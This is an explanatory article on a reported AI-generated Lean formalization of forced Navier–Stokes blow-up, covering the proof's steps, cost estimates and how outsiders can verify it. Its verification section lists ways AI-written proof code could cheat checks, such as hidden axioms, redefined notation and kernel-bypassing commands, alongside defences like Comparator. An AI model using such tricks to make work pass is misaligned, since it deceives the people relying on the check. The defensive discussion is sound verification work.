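In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) replace the cycles with a fixed-point argument, which solves for all the corrections at neighbouring scales together. They credit OpenAI with the wedge condition and a way of changing the vortex at one radius without disturbing it farther out, both of which they keep.

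The flow still has to fit inside a bounded region and start from rest, so OpenAI cuts it off using a function that is 1 near the singularity and 0 farther away and at early times. Multiplying the whole velocity by this function would break incompressibility, so OpenAI writes most of the flow as the curl of another field, multiplies that field by the function, and then takes the curl, which always has zero divergence. The rest of the flow circles the axis at a speed that is the same all the way round, so it stays incompressible when multiplied directly.

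The force must also continue smoothly after the flow breaks down. OpenAI shows that each derivative of the force has a limit at time 1, then constructs a smooth continuation that matches those limits and is zero from time 2 onwards.

At time 1, the force and all its derivatives are zero at the point where the velocity becomes infinite. Lei and Ren's simplified proof also yields flows that break down under arbitrarily weak forces. They restart the flow shortly before the blow-up and rescale it, so that it begins with a smooth, nonzero velocity. This is good evidence that the singularity is not built into the force.

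### Ruling out every other flow

When the force is rough, a second, better-behaved flow can exist under the same force. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo constructed two different generalized solutions that start from rest under the same force, which is singular at the initial time. OpenAI's force is smooth, and the written proof uses a uniqueness lemma, Lemma 10.5, to rule out a second, better-behaved flow.

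Let u be the constructed flow, v a supposed global solution, and w = v − u their difference. Let π be the difference of their pressures. Subtracting the two sets of equations removes the force:

```
∂w/∂t + (v · ∇)w + (w · ∇)u  =  ∆w − ∇π        ∇ · w = 0
```

The periodic case is simpler. Multiplying by w and integrating over one cube removes the pressure term, thanks to the periodic pressures, and also the term with v, because v is incompressible. This leaves

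```
½ d/dt ∫|w|²  +  ∫|∇w|²   =   −∫ (w · ∇)u · w   ≤   M ∫|w|²
```

where M is the largest size of the gradient of u up to some time T before 1. The integral of |∇w|² is never negative, so dropping it preserves the inequality. If E(t) is the integral of |w|² at time t, then E grows at a rate of at most 2M·E, so

```
E(t)  ≤  E(0) · exp(2Mt)
```

Both flows start from rest, so E(0) = 0. E then stays zero even if M is enormous, because zero times exp(2,000,000) is still zero. The argument works for every T below 1, but it fails at time 1, where M becomes infinite.

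So v equals u at all times before 1. OpenAI shows that the speed of u goes to infinity along points that approach the centre of the vortex as time approaches 1. But v is smooth through time 1, so its speed is bounded near the centre, which gives the contradiction needed to prove the Lean theorem.

### When the fluid fills all of space

This calculation is not yet justified on all of space. The supposed solution v has finite energy, but its derivatives and pressure may not decay at large distances, so the integrals might not exist. There are also no opposite faces across which terms can cancel, as they do on a cube.

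OpenAI therefore uses a weight. Take a smooth function φ that is 1 on the unit ball and 0 farther out, and set χ_R(x) = φ(x/R)⁸. Multiplying the equation by χ_R·w counts everything within distance R fully and ignores everything far away. The cost is three additional terms on the right-hand side, all from the shell where χ_R falls from 1 to 0:

```
½ ∫ |w|² ∆χ_R   +   ½ ∫ |w|² v · ∇χ_R   +   ∫ π w · ∇χ_R
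```

The first comes from viscosity and is at most a constant divided by R².

The second term is transport through the shell. For large R, the constructed flow is zero there, so v = w and the term is a constant times the integral of |w|³ near the shell, divided by R. OpenAI bounds it with the Sobolev inequality, which in three dimensions controls the integral of a function's sixth power through the integral of its squared gradient. The resulting bound contains ∫χ_R|∇w|² to the power 3/4. The viscous term on the left contains the same integral to the first power, which is higher, so it absorbs the bound. The eighth power in χ_R helps here because the gradient of φ⁸ is 8φ⁷∇φ, which has enough factors of φ to give each w in the estimate its own cutoff.

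The third term contains the pressure and is the hardest. Taking the divergence of the equation for w gives

```
−∆π = Σ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ gᵢⱼ        gᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ − uᵢuⱼ
```

Finding π at a single point requires the velocities everywhere at that moment. In an incompressible fluid, pressure acts instantly at any distance, so a cutoff can't isolate one region from the rest. The equation also determines π only up to adding a function whose Laplacian is zero. One such function is −x₁, the pressure of the uniformly accelerating flow in the previous section.

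OpenAI first determines the pressure gradient. A Fourier transform splits a function into waves, and for each wave, with frequency ξ, the equation for π has an obvious solution, obtained by multiplying the transform of gᵢⱼ by −ξᵢξⱼ/|ξ|² and summing over i and j. Multiplying a function's transform by iξᵢ/|ξ| is called applying a Riesz transform, so this solution, written π\*, applies two Riesz transforms in a row.

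The difference between ∇π and ∇π\* satisfies Laplace's equation, so its Fourier transform can be nonzero only at zero frequency. Bounded energy implies that the Fourier transform of the difference, after averaging over time, is an ordinary function. An ordinary function that is nonzero only at a single point counts as zero, so the two gradients agree. The argument fails for the pressure −x₁ only because its flow has infinite energy. The gradient of −x₁ is constant, and the Fourier transform of a constant is an infinite spike at zero frequency, which is not an ordinary function.

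It remains to bound π\* in the shell. OpenAI moves the cutoff inside the Riesz transforms, which introduces an error that shrinks as R grows. With E_R for the integral of χ_R|w|², everything combines into

```
½ dE_R/dt  +  ½ ∫ χ_R |∇w|²   ≤   M · E_R  +  C/R
```

E_R starts at zero, so up to time T it stays below a constant divided by R. As R goes to infinity, w must be zero everywhere.

### From the paper to the files

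Bastounis and colleagues traced several of these steps into the repository, and the names there are unusually easy to match with the paper.

| In the written proof | In the repository |
|---|---|
| Fourier series in the correction cycle (Lemma 8.6) | `SmoothFamilyTorusInverse.lean` |
| The cutoff φ(x/R) and the weight χ_R | `ComparisonCutoffs.cutoff`, `ComparisonCutoffs.weight` |
| The products gᵢⱼ | `tensorDiff` |
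| Square root of ∫χ_R\|∇w\|² | `dissipationRoot` |
| Assumptions on the two flows and their pressures | `PressureRecovery.Hypotheses` |
| Bound on the pressure term | `R3/PressureFlux.lean` |

The main theorem in `PressureFlux` has the following shape, with invented names for the two sides of the inequality:

```lean
∃ C, 0 ≤ C ∧ ∀ R ≥ 1, ∀ t ∈ Ioo 0 T,
  |pressureTerm R t| ≤ C * bound R t
```

`Ioo 0 T` is the set of times strictly between 0 and T. The constant C comes before R, so a single constant has to work for every radius. If C grew with R, it could cancel the division by R, and the argument would fail. OpenAI states this requirement in a sentence about notation at the start of the written proof's argument, and the Lean version expresses it through the order of the quantifiers. The kernel checks every later use against that order.

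The same file uses the lemma `spatial_smooth` from `PeriodicUniqueness` to show that each flow is smooth in space at a fixed time, which does not depend on periodicity. So the whole-space and periodic halves of the project share at least some of their supporting results.

The word "torus" in `SmoothFamilyTorusInverse` is misleading for anyone who has just read statement D. This torus is not the space the fluid occupies. It is an auxiliary two-dimensional torus that OpenAI uses to keep track of the ripples' oscillations and to keep overlapping ripples apart. In every correction cycle, OpenAI has to solve an equation on it:

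```
(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁  +  ∂φ/∂y₂  =  F
```

F is a known error with average zero, and φ now stands for the unknown correction. For a wave with whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂, the left side just multiplies by 2πi·((√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂), so solving the equation means dividing by that number. The danger is that it could be extremely small. Put m = k₂ − k₁, so that the number in brackets is m + √2·k₁. Then

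```
(m + √2·k₁)(m − √2·k₁)  =  m² − 2k₁²
```

The right side is an integer, and it is nonzero unless both frequencies are zero, because √2 is irrational. The divisor is therefore at least 1/|m − √2·k₁|, which shrinks no faster than one over the frequency. Division loses about one derivative of F, and summing the Fourier series loses a few more. The Lean version requires one more derivative than the written lemma does.

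GPT-6 Astra represented repeated derivatives in this file as lists of true and false values. `false` stands for a derivative in y₁ and `true` for one in y₂, so `[false, false, true]` means two derivatives in y₁ and one in y₂. The list's length is the order of the derivative, which makes induction convenient.

### Working around a missing theorem

For the pressure estimate, OpenAI's written proof cites the standard theorem that Riesz transforms are bounded on Lᵖ for every p strictly between 1 and infinity. This means that if the p-th power of a function's absolute value has a finite integral, the same is true of its Riesz transform, and the second integral is at most a fixed constant times the first. A paper can simply cite this theorem, but in Lean it must already be in a library or someone has to prove it.

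Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof needs only the case p = 2. This case is much easier, because a Riesz transform multiplies each frequency by a number of absolute value at most 1, and the total of the squares can be computed frequency by frequency. To make p = 2 sufficient, GPT-6 Astra moved the Riesz transforms off the products gᵢⱼ and onto a smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded region. It then used the Sobolev inequality to get back to the sixth powers it needed. The resulting bound differs slightly from the paper's but serves the same purpose.

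The repository also contains a similar pressure bound in `R3StressPressureEstimate.lean`. Lean compiles it, but as far as Bastounis and colleagues could tell, the final theorem never uses it. It may be left over from an earlier attempt.

### What others had already put into Lean

Mathlib supplied much of the general analysis. It gained more than 15,000 theorems between March and July 2026, by the count in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). It already contained a general form of the Sobolev inequality, and its definition `MemLp` appears throughout the code Bastounis and colleagues print. Other groups had worked on related topics, such as the 2025 formalization of Schwartz functions cited in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026). Schwartz functions are the smooth functions that satisfy the decay condition Fefferman places on the initial velocity.

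Major theorems about differential equations arrived in Lean only shortly before OpenAI's release. In April 2026, *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (Armstrong and Kempe, 2026) described a proof that solutions of certain equations are continuous even when the coefficients are very rough. Armstrong and Kempe first had to write about 20,000 lines on Sobolev spaces, whose functions have derivatives only in a generalized sense. To their knowledge, no proof assistant had such spaces on bounded regions before.

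Lean versions of other parts of Navier–Stokes theory appeared around the same time as OpenAI's. Weinan Wang's *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* covers an unforced fluid that is at rest along the walls of any bounded region of the plane. The Galerkin method approximates the flow by a combination of finitely many basic patterns, which turns the fluid equations into ordinary differential equations. These equations have solutions for all time because the fluid can't gain energy. Wang then lets the number of patterns go to infinity and shows that some sequence of the approximations converges to a generalized solution.

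Wang also worked around missing theory. Textbooks usually take the patterns from the Stokes operator, a version of the Laplacian for incompressible flows. This requires a good deal of theory about the operator. Wang instead obtained them from an abstract theorem about compact maps between two spaces of functions, so the Lean proof never needs the operator. GPT-6 Astra's use of p = 2 similarly replaced a large piece of standard theory with a slightly unusual argument that used tools already available.

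Uda independently formalized the existence of generalized solutions in three dimensions without a force, both on the torus and on all of space. This is essentially the part of the problem that Leray settled in 1934. Uda does not claim that the solutions are smooth or unique. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists four theorems that use only Lean's three standard axioms.

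OpenAI's theorem needed different mathematics from either of these. Wang and Uda prove that a solution exists for every suitable starting velocity by extracting it from a sequence of approximations, without describing it. OpenAI had to write down one particular flow in enough detail to control every derivative of its force. But both that flow and any competing solution are smooth, so most of the argument can use ordinary derivatives, and OpenAI avoided much of the theory of generalized solutions that made up a large part of the earlier work.

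## How was the Lean proof made, and how much work did the AI save?

The Lean proof avoided a lot of theory by working with smooth flows, but GPT-6 Astra still had to turn a 166-page paper into about 230,000 lines of code, which took 17 hours. OpenAI described this step in one sentence of its announcement, giving the time and the model's name, but gave much more detail about the search for the proof.

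### From a rumour to a proof in 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September its staff heard that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, a rumour that later led to a dispute over credit. They decided to try the new model on all the problems that were still open.

OpenAI ran copies of the model at the same time as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents worked on both possible answers. It also set some easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. After that surprising result, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof into their prompts.

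During the effort, OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

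People steered the search by choosing the versions of the problem, moving agents around and deciding when to pool results. But OpenAI says the mathematical ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents.

### Seventeen hours with GPT-6 Astra

The Lean proof was ready on 6 September, two days before OpenAI published it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for the formalization, although it describes the internal model as significantly more capable. It doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that Lean gives constant feedback. An agent can write a step, read the error message and try again, whereas it has no such signal when looking for a new idea about vortices. GPT-6 Astra was also already on sale, so outsiders can attempt this kind of work.

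OpenAI has not disclosed how many agents worked on the Lean proof, how many tokens they used, what they cost or how much people guided them. It also hasn't said whether GPT-6 Astra worked from the finished paper or from the agents' notes, or how much of the 17 hours went to writing and how much to checking. The repository also contains the Euler proof, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the 17 hours include it.

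Several agents almost certainly worked in parallel. The 230,000 lines were written in 17 hours, which is almost four lines a second. At a guess of 15 tokens a line, a single agent would have had to produce nearly 60 tokens of correct Lean every second, with no time to think, fail or wait for the compiler. Liu attributes the release to a large swarm of agents, but doesn't separate the Lean step from the search for the proof.

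### Cook's four orders of magnitude

On 9 September the mathematician John D. Cook published a blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, on how much labour those 17 hours had replaced. He started from a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person 40 hours. Research papers are denser and can cite anything ever published, so he supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. With 166 pages, this gives

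```
40 × 20 × 166   =  132,800 person-hours
132,800 / 17    ≈  7,800
```

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 66 years. Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 10,000 and called this revolutionary. The arithmetic is right, and the drop in human effort is surely enormous. But the inputs vary a lot in quality, and the final division doesn't measure cost.

The rule that a textbook page takes 40 hours to formalize comes from *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005), which also estimated that writing the same page informally takes half a day. At the time, they wrote, no mathematician used a proof assistant to check or develop new work. Wiedijk had based a similar estimate, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, on two data points, a project in Nijmegen and the library of a proof assistant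 called Mizar. He settled on 2.5 years of work per megabyte of formal text. For 4,800 textbook pages, that came to about 140 years, or somewhat more than a week a page.

The labour needed for a single page can differ hugely from an average like this. Wiedijk's example is the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop in the plane has an inside and an outside. A textbook may pass over it in a few lines, but the Mizar project had spent about four years of labour on it and still hadn't finished.

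Other experts have given lower figures. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes Avigad and Harrison's 2014 estimate that an expert in ideal circumstances can formalize half a page to a page of substantial mathematics in a long day. Bernstein took a few weeks each to formalize the theorems of four of his own research projects. For two further papers, he expected to spend a few months each just adding the missing background to a library.

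The factor of 20 is a guess, and Cook presents it as one ("Say a research article takes 20 times more effort"). Starting from the size of the finished Lean proof avoids it. Barendregt and Wiedijk mention a formal proof of the prime number theorem that took 998 kilobytes and almost 30,000 lines, or about 33 bytes a line. At that density, the Lean proof's 230,000 lines come to between seven and eight megabytes. Wiedijk's rate then gives 19 years of work, or about 38,000 hours, which is equivalent to using a factor of 6 instead of 20.

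The estimate is much smaller at Bernstein's pace. His longest example has 9,951 lines, and the Lean proof is 23 times as long. If "a few weeks" means three, the Lean proof would have taken about 70 weeks of work.

| Basis of the estimate | Person-hours | Divided by 17 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cook: 40 hours × 20 × 166 pages | 132,800 | 7,800 |
| Wiedijk's rate per megabyte | about 38,000 | 2,200 |
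| Bernstein's pace per line | about 2,800 | 160 |

The estimate in the bottom row is probably too low, because Bernstein was formalizing theorems he had just proved himself. He also warns that line counts are a poor predictor of effort. The middle estimate could be too high or too low, because AI-written Lean may be wordier than a person's, but the rate dates from a time when libraries were much poorer. Nobody has formalized this proof by hand, so none of the three estimates can be tested.

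Counting the paper's 166 pages assumes that GPT-6 Astra translated it as written. Bastounis and colleagues found places where it proved a step differently, such as the pressure estimate. A human team would look for shortcuts too, and good ones could save months. But if the 17 hours also cover the 56-page Euler paper, Cook's method gives a higher estimate of 177,600 person-hours.

Cook's formula divides hours of human labour by the 17 hours of clock time the Lean proof took. It leaves out the number of agents, which affects the cost. If 10,000 agents had worked on the Lean proof, as they did on the search, the total would be 170,000 agent-hours, more than the hours of human labour in Cook's estimate. The real number of agents may be far smaller.

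Comparing elapsed times is fairer. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project on a theorem of Clausen and Scholze, took a community of volunteers about eighteen months. That is around 13,000 hours, nearly 800 times as long as GPT-6 Astra needed for a different and perhaps harder theorem.

Cook's ratio makes sense only if one OpenAI employee watched the whole run and nobody else was involved, because then the 17 hours would also be the human labour. But that leaves out everyone who built the system, and OpenAI hasn't said who supervised the run.

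### The commenter who described another project

According to OpenAI's announcement, the agents first found the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalized it. One reader of Cook's post objected that the formal proof had grown step by step in Lean with the help of a tool called Prove2Me, and quoted an announcement: "The effort succeeded when we switched to using Prove2Me". That quotation is from Anthropic and is about its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, published a few days earlier. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Prove2Me.

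Anyone can use Prove2Me, so OpenAI could have used it, but the comment isn't evidence that it did. The commenter's broader point is that the real achievement is the machinery for checking what language models produce, and that point doesn't depend on the mix-up.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The Fermat project is still the best available comparison because Anthropic described how it worked. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model turned a later exposition of that proof into Lean.

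Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. Prove2Me, which Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026), gave them a shared graph in which each theorem is a node linked to the theorems its proof uses. An agent finds a node without a proof, works on it and posts the result. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so an agent can use a theorem that another agent is still proving, much as a person writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof in a draft. Each theorem has a plain-English description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

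If a statement in the middle of the map is false, the agents above it build on something that nobody can prove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early.

People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and no mathematics. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

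The formalization has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, of which some 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs one of those projects, with a grant of £1 million over five years to formalize a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and wondered whether it had spent more than £1 million in its eleven days. He had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic proved the whole thing. But that was only part of the work the grant pays for. Buzzard also promised a document that helps people explore the modern proof, which he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to produce, and additions to Mathlib, which he is still making. Anthropic's code is not yet in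 a form that Mathlib would accept.

A third project, from Meta, used many more agents to produce less code. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude 4.5 Opus to translate a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean.

| | Lines of Lean | Time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | 230,000 | 17 hours | not disclosed |
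| Anthropic, Fermat | 13 million | 11 days | dozens |
| Gloeckle and colleagues, 500-page textbook | 130,000 | 1 week | 30,000 in total |

Anthropic's agents produced about 49,000 lines an hour, more than three times OpenAI's rate. At that speed they would have written 230,000 lines in under five hours. A few dozen agents could therefore have been enough for the Navier–Stokes proof, although ripples in a vortex may well be harder to formalize correctly than elliptic curves. The textbook shows that using many agents doesn't guarantee speed.

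The Navier–Stokes proof was not unusually big for long. Two more Lean libraries came out on the same day in November. Liu puts the one for Buckmaster and Alpöge's unforced blow-up at about 600,000 lines and the one for the Riemann hypothesis at a reported 17 million.

### What the computing may have cost

Another commenter on Cook's post compared money instead of hours. This person wrote that the Lean step used $1 million or $2 million of computing, which would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. Cook's 132,800 hours are about 13 times that, so the AI would have made the job about 13 times cheaper, far less than four orders of magnitude.

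The commenter gives no source for the $1–2 million, and OpenAI has published no figure, but public token prices help show whether it is reasonable. Writing on the day of the release, Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, $1–2 million would buy 20 to 40 billion output tokens. Anthropic used about six billion to formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than fifty times as many lines as the Navier–Stokes proof.

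At Anthropic's average of about 460 output tokens per line, the Navier–Stokes proof would have needed roughly 106 million output tokens, costing about $5,300. The total would be higher because agents constantly reread their own files and earlier work, and providers charge for that too. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes seven research papers formalized with Claude, breaks down the cost for two of them. Rereading accounted for about 95% of that cost at list prices. If output made up the remaining 5% for the Navier–Stokes proof as well, the total would be around $100,000.

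This calculation is rough because its ratios come from other models and other mathematics. The Fermat agents had a polished exposition to follow, while GPT-6 Astra had a proof that was hours old. OpenAI may also have run many attempts in parallel to finish quickly, and list prices differ from what OpenAI pays to run its own model. Still, the calculation suggests that the commenter's figure is more likely too high than too low.

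The cost of human labour is just as uncertain. The commenter's numbers imply a wage of $100 to $200 an hour. Bernstein quotes a 2008 estimate by Thomas Hales of $150 for a page, or a week's work, at an outsourced wage. At that price Cook's 132,800 hours would cost about $500,000, and a machine costing $1 million would be more expensive. Few people who can follow this proof would work for under $4 an hour, so the commenter's wage is more sensible. At that wage, the saving in money is between fourfold and a few hundredfold, using either Cook's or Wiedijk's estimate of the labour.

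Evidence from projects with published costs also suggests that AI saves less money than time. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that their computing cost as much as the salaries of a team of human experts, or less. Their agents took one week to formalize a 500-page book that would take a person about ten years by Barendregt and Wiedijk's rule.

Smaller projects already cost little. The seven papers in *Beyond the Library* would have cost $13,681 at list prices, but flat-rate subscriptions brought the bill down to about $1,200 over six months. Using three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

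### Security policies, contracts and critical software

Cook is more interested in other uses for cheap formal proofs than in fluids. He already uses AI to produce formal proofs that check his work for blog posts, which he would never do if each one cost a week's salary. He suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions, that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits someone's liability to a certain amount, or that a mission-critical algorithm is correct. He expects these problems to be easier than research mathematics and the return to be easier to measure.

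A commenter pointed out that Google and Amazon have used formal methods to look for bugs for more than a decade. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's S3 storage service runs an automatic solver about a billion times a day as part of its security controls. Nobody has to write a proof for the solver, but it handles only questions in a simple logical language. Lean can express almost any mathematical property, but someone has to find the proof. AI makes the biggest difference for properties that are too complicated for a solver and not important enough to justify months of an expert's time.

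In the best reply to Cook, a commenter argued that the bottleneck moves to the specification, whose correctness no proof checker can verify. Barendregt had made the same point about industry in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (2007), writing that quality ultimately depends on careful specification.

Lean could accept a correct proof that no single claim on Cook's smart contract pays out more than $1 million. If the contract allows ten claims, the owner could still lose $10 million, because the theorem doesn't limit the total payout. Someone has to understand both the Lean statement and the business to notice that this is the wrong theorem.

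Research projects such as *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalized papers in economics and computation, are running into the same problem. By July 2026 the library had 24 papers and almost a million lines of Lean. Lean had checked the proofs, and language models had compared the formal statements with the papers. A person who can read Lean still had to confirm that the statements have the right meaning, which the project's own progress report lists as the "expensive" part.

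Navier–Stokes was an unusually favourable case because Fefferman's problem description already provided the specification. A company that wants to verify its security policy has to write its own. The same commenter noted that quick proofs help with that too. If a proof takes an afternoon instead of a year, the company can try a specification, find that it permits something absurd, and revise it the next day.

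## How can an outsider check the Lean proof?

The Navier–Stokes problem came with a published specification, but someone outside OpenAI still has to confirm that 230,000 lines of AI-written code meet it. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post of 12 November, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one:

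1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard wrote the post after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Buzzard thinks Lean code is an important signal, but only once somebody has run the tests, and for many of the October papers nobody had. He had no reason to expect failures. The Navier–Stokes proof came out a month earlier in its own repository, and the same questions apply to it.

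### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Buzzard gives an example of a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the definition because a proposition doesn't have to be true to be well-formed. Requiring a and b to be positive makes the statement true.

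Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice this slip. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof still compiles and nothing looks wrong.

The Lean theorem can also be correct but different from the theorem in the paper. By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 October results that came with Lean code have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes the Lean code for the collection's document on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap. OpenAI never claimed that these files contained the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects it published before finishing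 some of the formalizations.

OpenAI states in its repository's README that the two Lean theorems are Fefferman's statements C and D, so any mismatch would be an error. Someone still has to compare the theorems' conditions with Fefferman's one by one.

That is a small job by current standards. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. C and D need far less code because Mathlib already has the derivatives and integrals they use.

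Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition of one group would leave a simple group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument is much weaker for C and D, because too strict a definition of a solution would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove.

Google DeepMind's Lean version of C and D is a better test, since nobody could have tailored it to fit OpenAI's proof. If someone proved in Lean that OpenAI's theorems imply DeepMind's, a reader would only need to check DeepMind's version.

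Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* suggests that errors of this kind are much more common than faulty proofs. Instances of an AI model write the site, and they asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling Lean code means running it, because tactics are programs. AI-generated code could in theory delete all of a user's files, so when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine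 with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled.

OpenAI's project is less than a fiftieth as long. It is also less than a tenth as long as Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). A good workstation is probably enough to check the proof, although the memory needed depends more on the heaviest files than on the total length.

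The build should use Lean 4.34.0-rc2, the version specified in the README. Two of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland tested no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, the current version in November. Changes in Lean had broken them, and the repairs did not change any statements. So if OpenAI's code fails to build under a newer version, that is not evidence against the proof.

Three months after the release, no outsider appears to have published a report of rebuilding or replaying OpenAI's repository. There is therefore no independent record of what hardware the check needs, how long it takes, or whether it succeeds.

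Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years to formalize, lists forced Navier–Stokes blow-up among the theorems that people or machines have formalized, but he doesn't describe building the code (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Bastounis and colleagues studied the code closely and accept that it establishes the theorem. Others have very likely compiled it without writing about it, and a failed build of such a famous proof would have been news. All this makes it likely that the code compiles, but a published build log would be better evidence and would take very little work to produce.

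### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Code can compile and display the right theorem without proving it. The simplest ways to cheat are to use `sorry` or add an axiom, but other ways are harder to spot.

Lean lets authors define their own notation. A file could, for example, make the symbol ∞ stand for ω. A reader would then see the smoothness condition `ContDiff ℝ ∞ f`, but Lean would have checked a nearly trivial theorem about analytic solutions. Lean also lets authors write programs that add theorems to a project, and some low-level commands bypass the kernel's check.

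In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers recommend different checks for "honest" and "malicious" proofs. The author of an honest proof may make mistakes but isn't trying to get around the system. The malicious category includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, whatever the model was trying to do. Most of GPT-6 Astra's code probably belongs there. The checks, from weakest to strongest, are:

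- A successful build with no warnings catches unfinished steps and honest bugs in tactics.
- `#print axioms` also catches a `sorry` or an invented axiom anywhere in the results that the theorem uses.
- A tool called lean4checker reads the compiled proofs from disk and runs them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a program added without a check. It can't protect against a deliberately malformed file.
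- Comparator, preferably with a second kernel, is the recommended check for any proof that might be malicious.

### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The user lists what to check in a short configuration file. For OpenAI's whole-space theorem it might look like this, with an invented theorem name:

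```json
{
  "theorem_names": ["breakdown_whole_space"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

1. The user supplies the challenge file with the statement to be proved, so the solution can't replace it with an easier one.
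2. Comparator builds the challenge and the solution in a sandbox called landrun. Programs inside can read the whole disk but can write to almost nothing except the project's build folder. This stops a malicious tactic from tampering with the rest of the machine.
3. Another tool, lean4export, turns the compiled files into a list of definitions, statements and proof terms. Comparator works from this list and avoids loading Lean's compiled files, which an attacker could have corrupted.
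4. Comparator checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution. This rules out altered definitions and misleading notation.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, here the standard three. This rules out `sorry`, invented axioms and results that depend on trusting Lean's compiler.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel, which checks every proof again. This rules out theorems that bypassed the kernel during the build.
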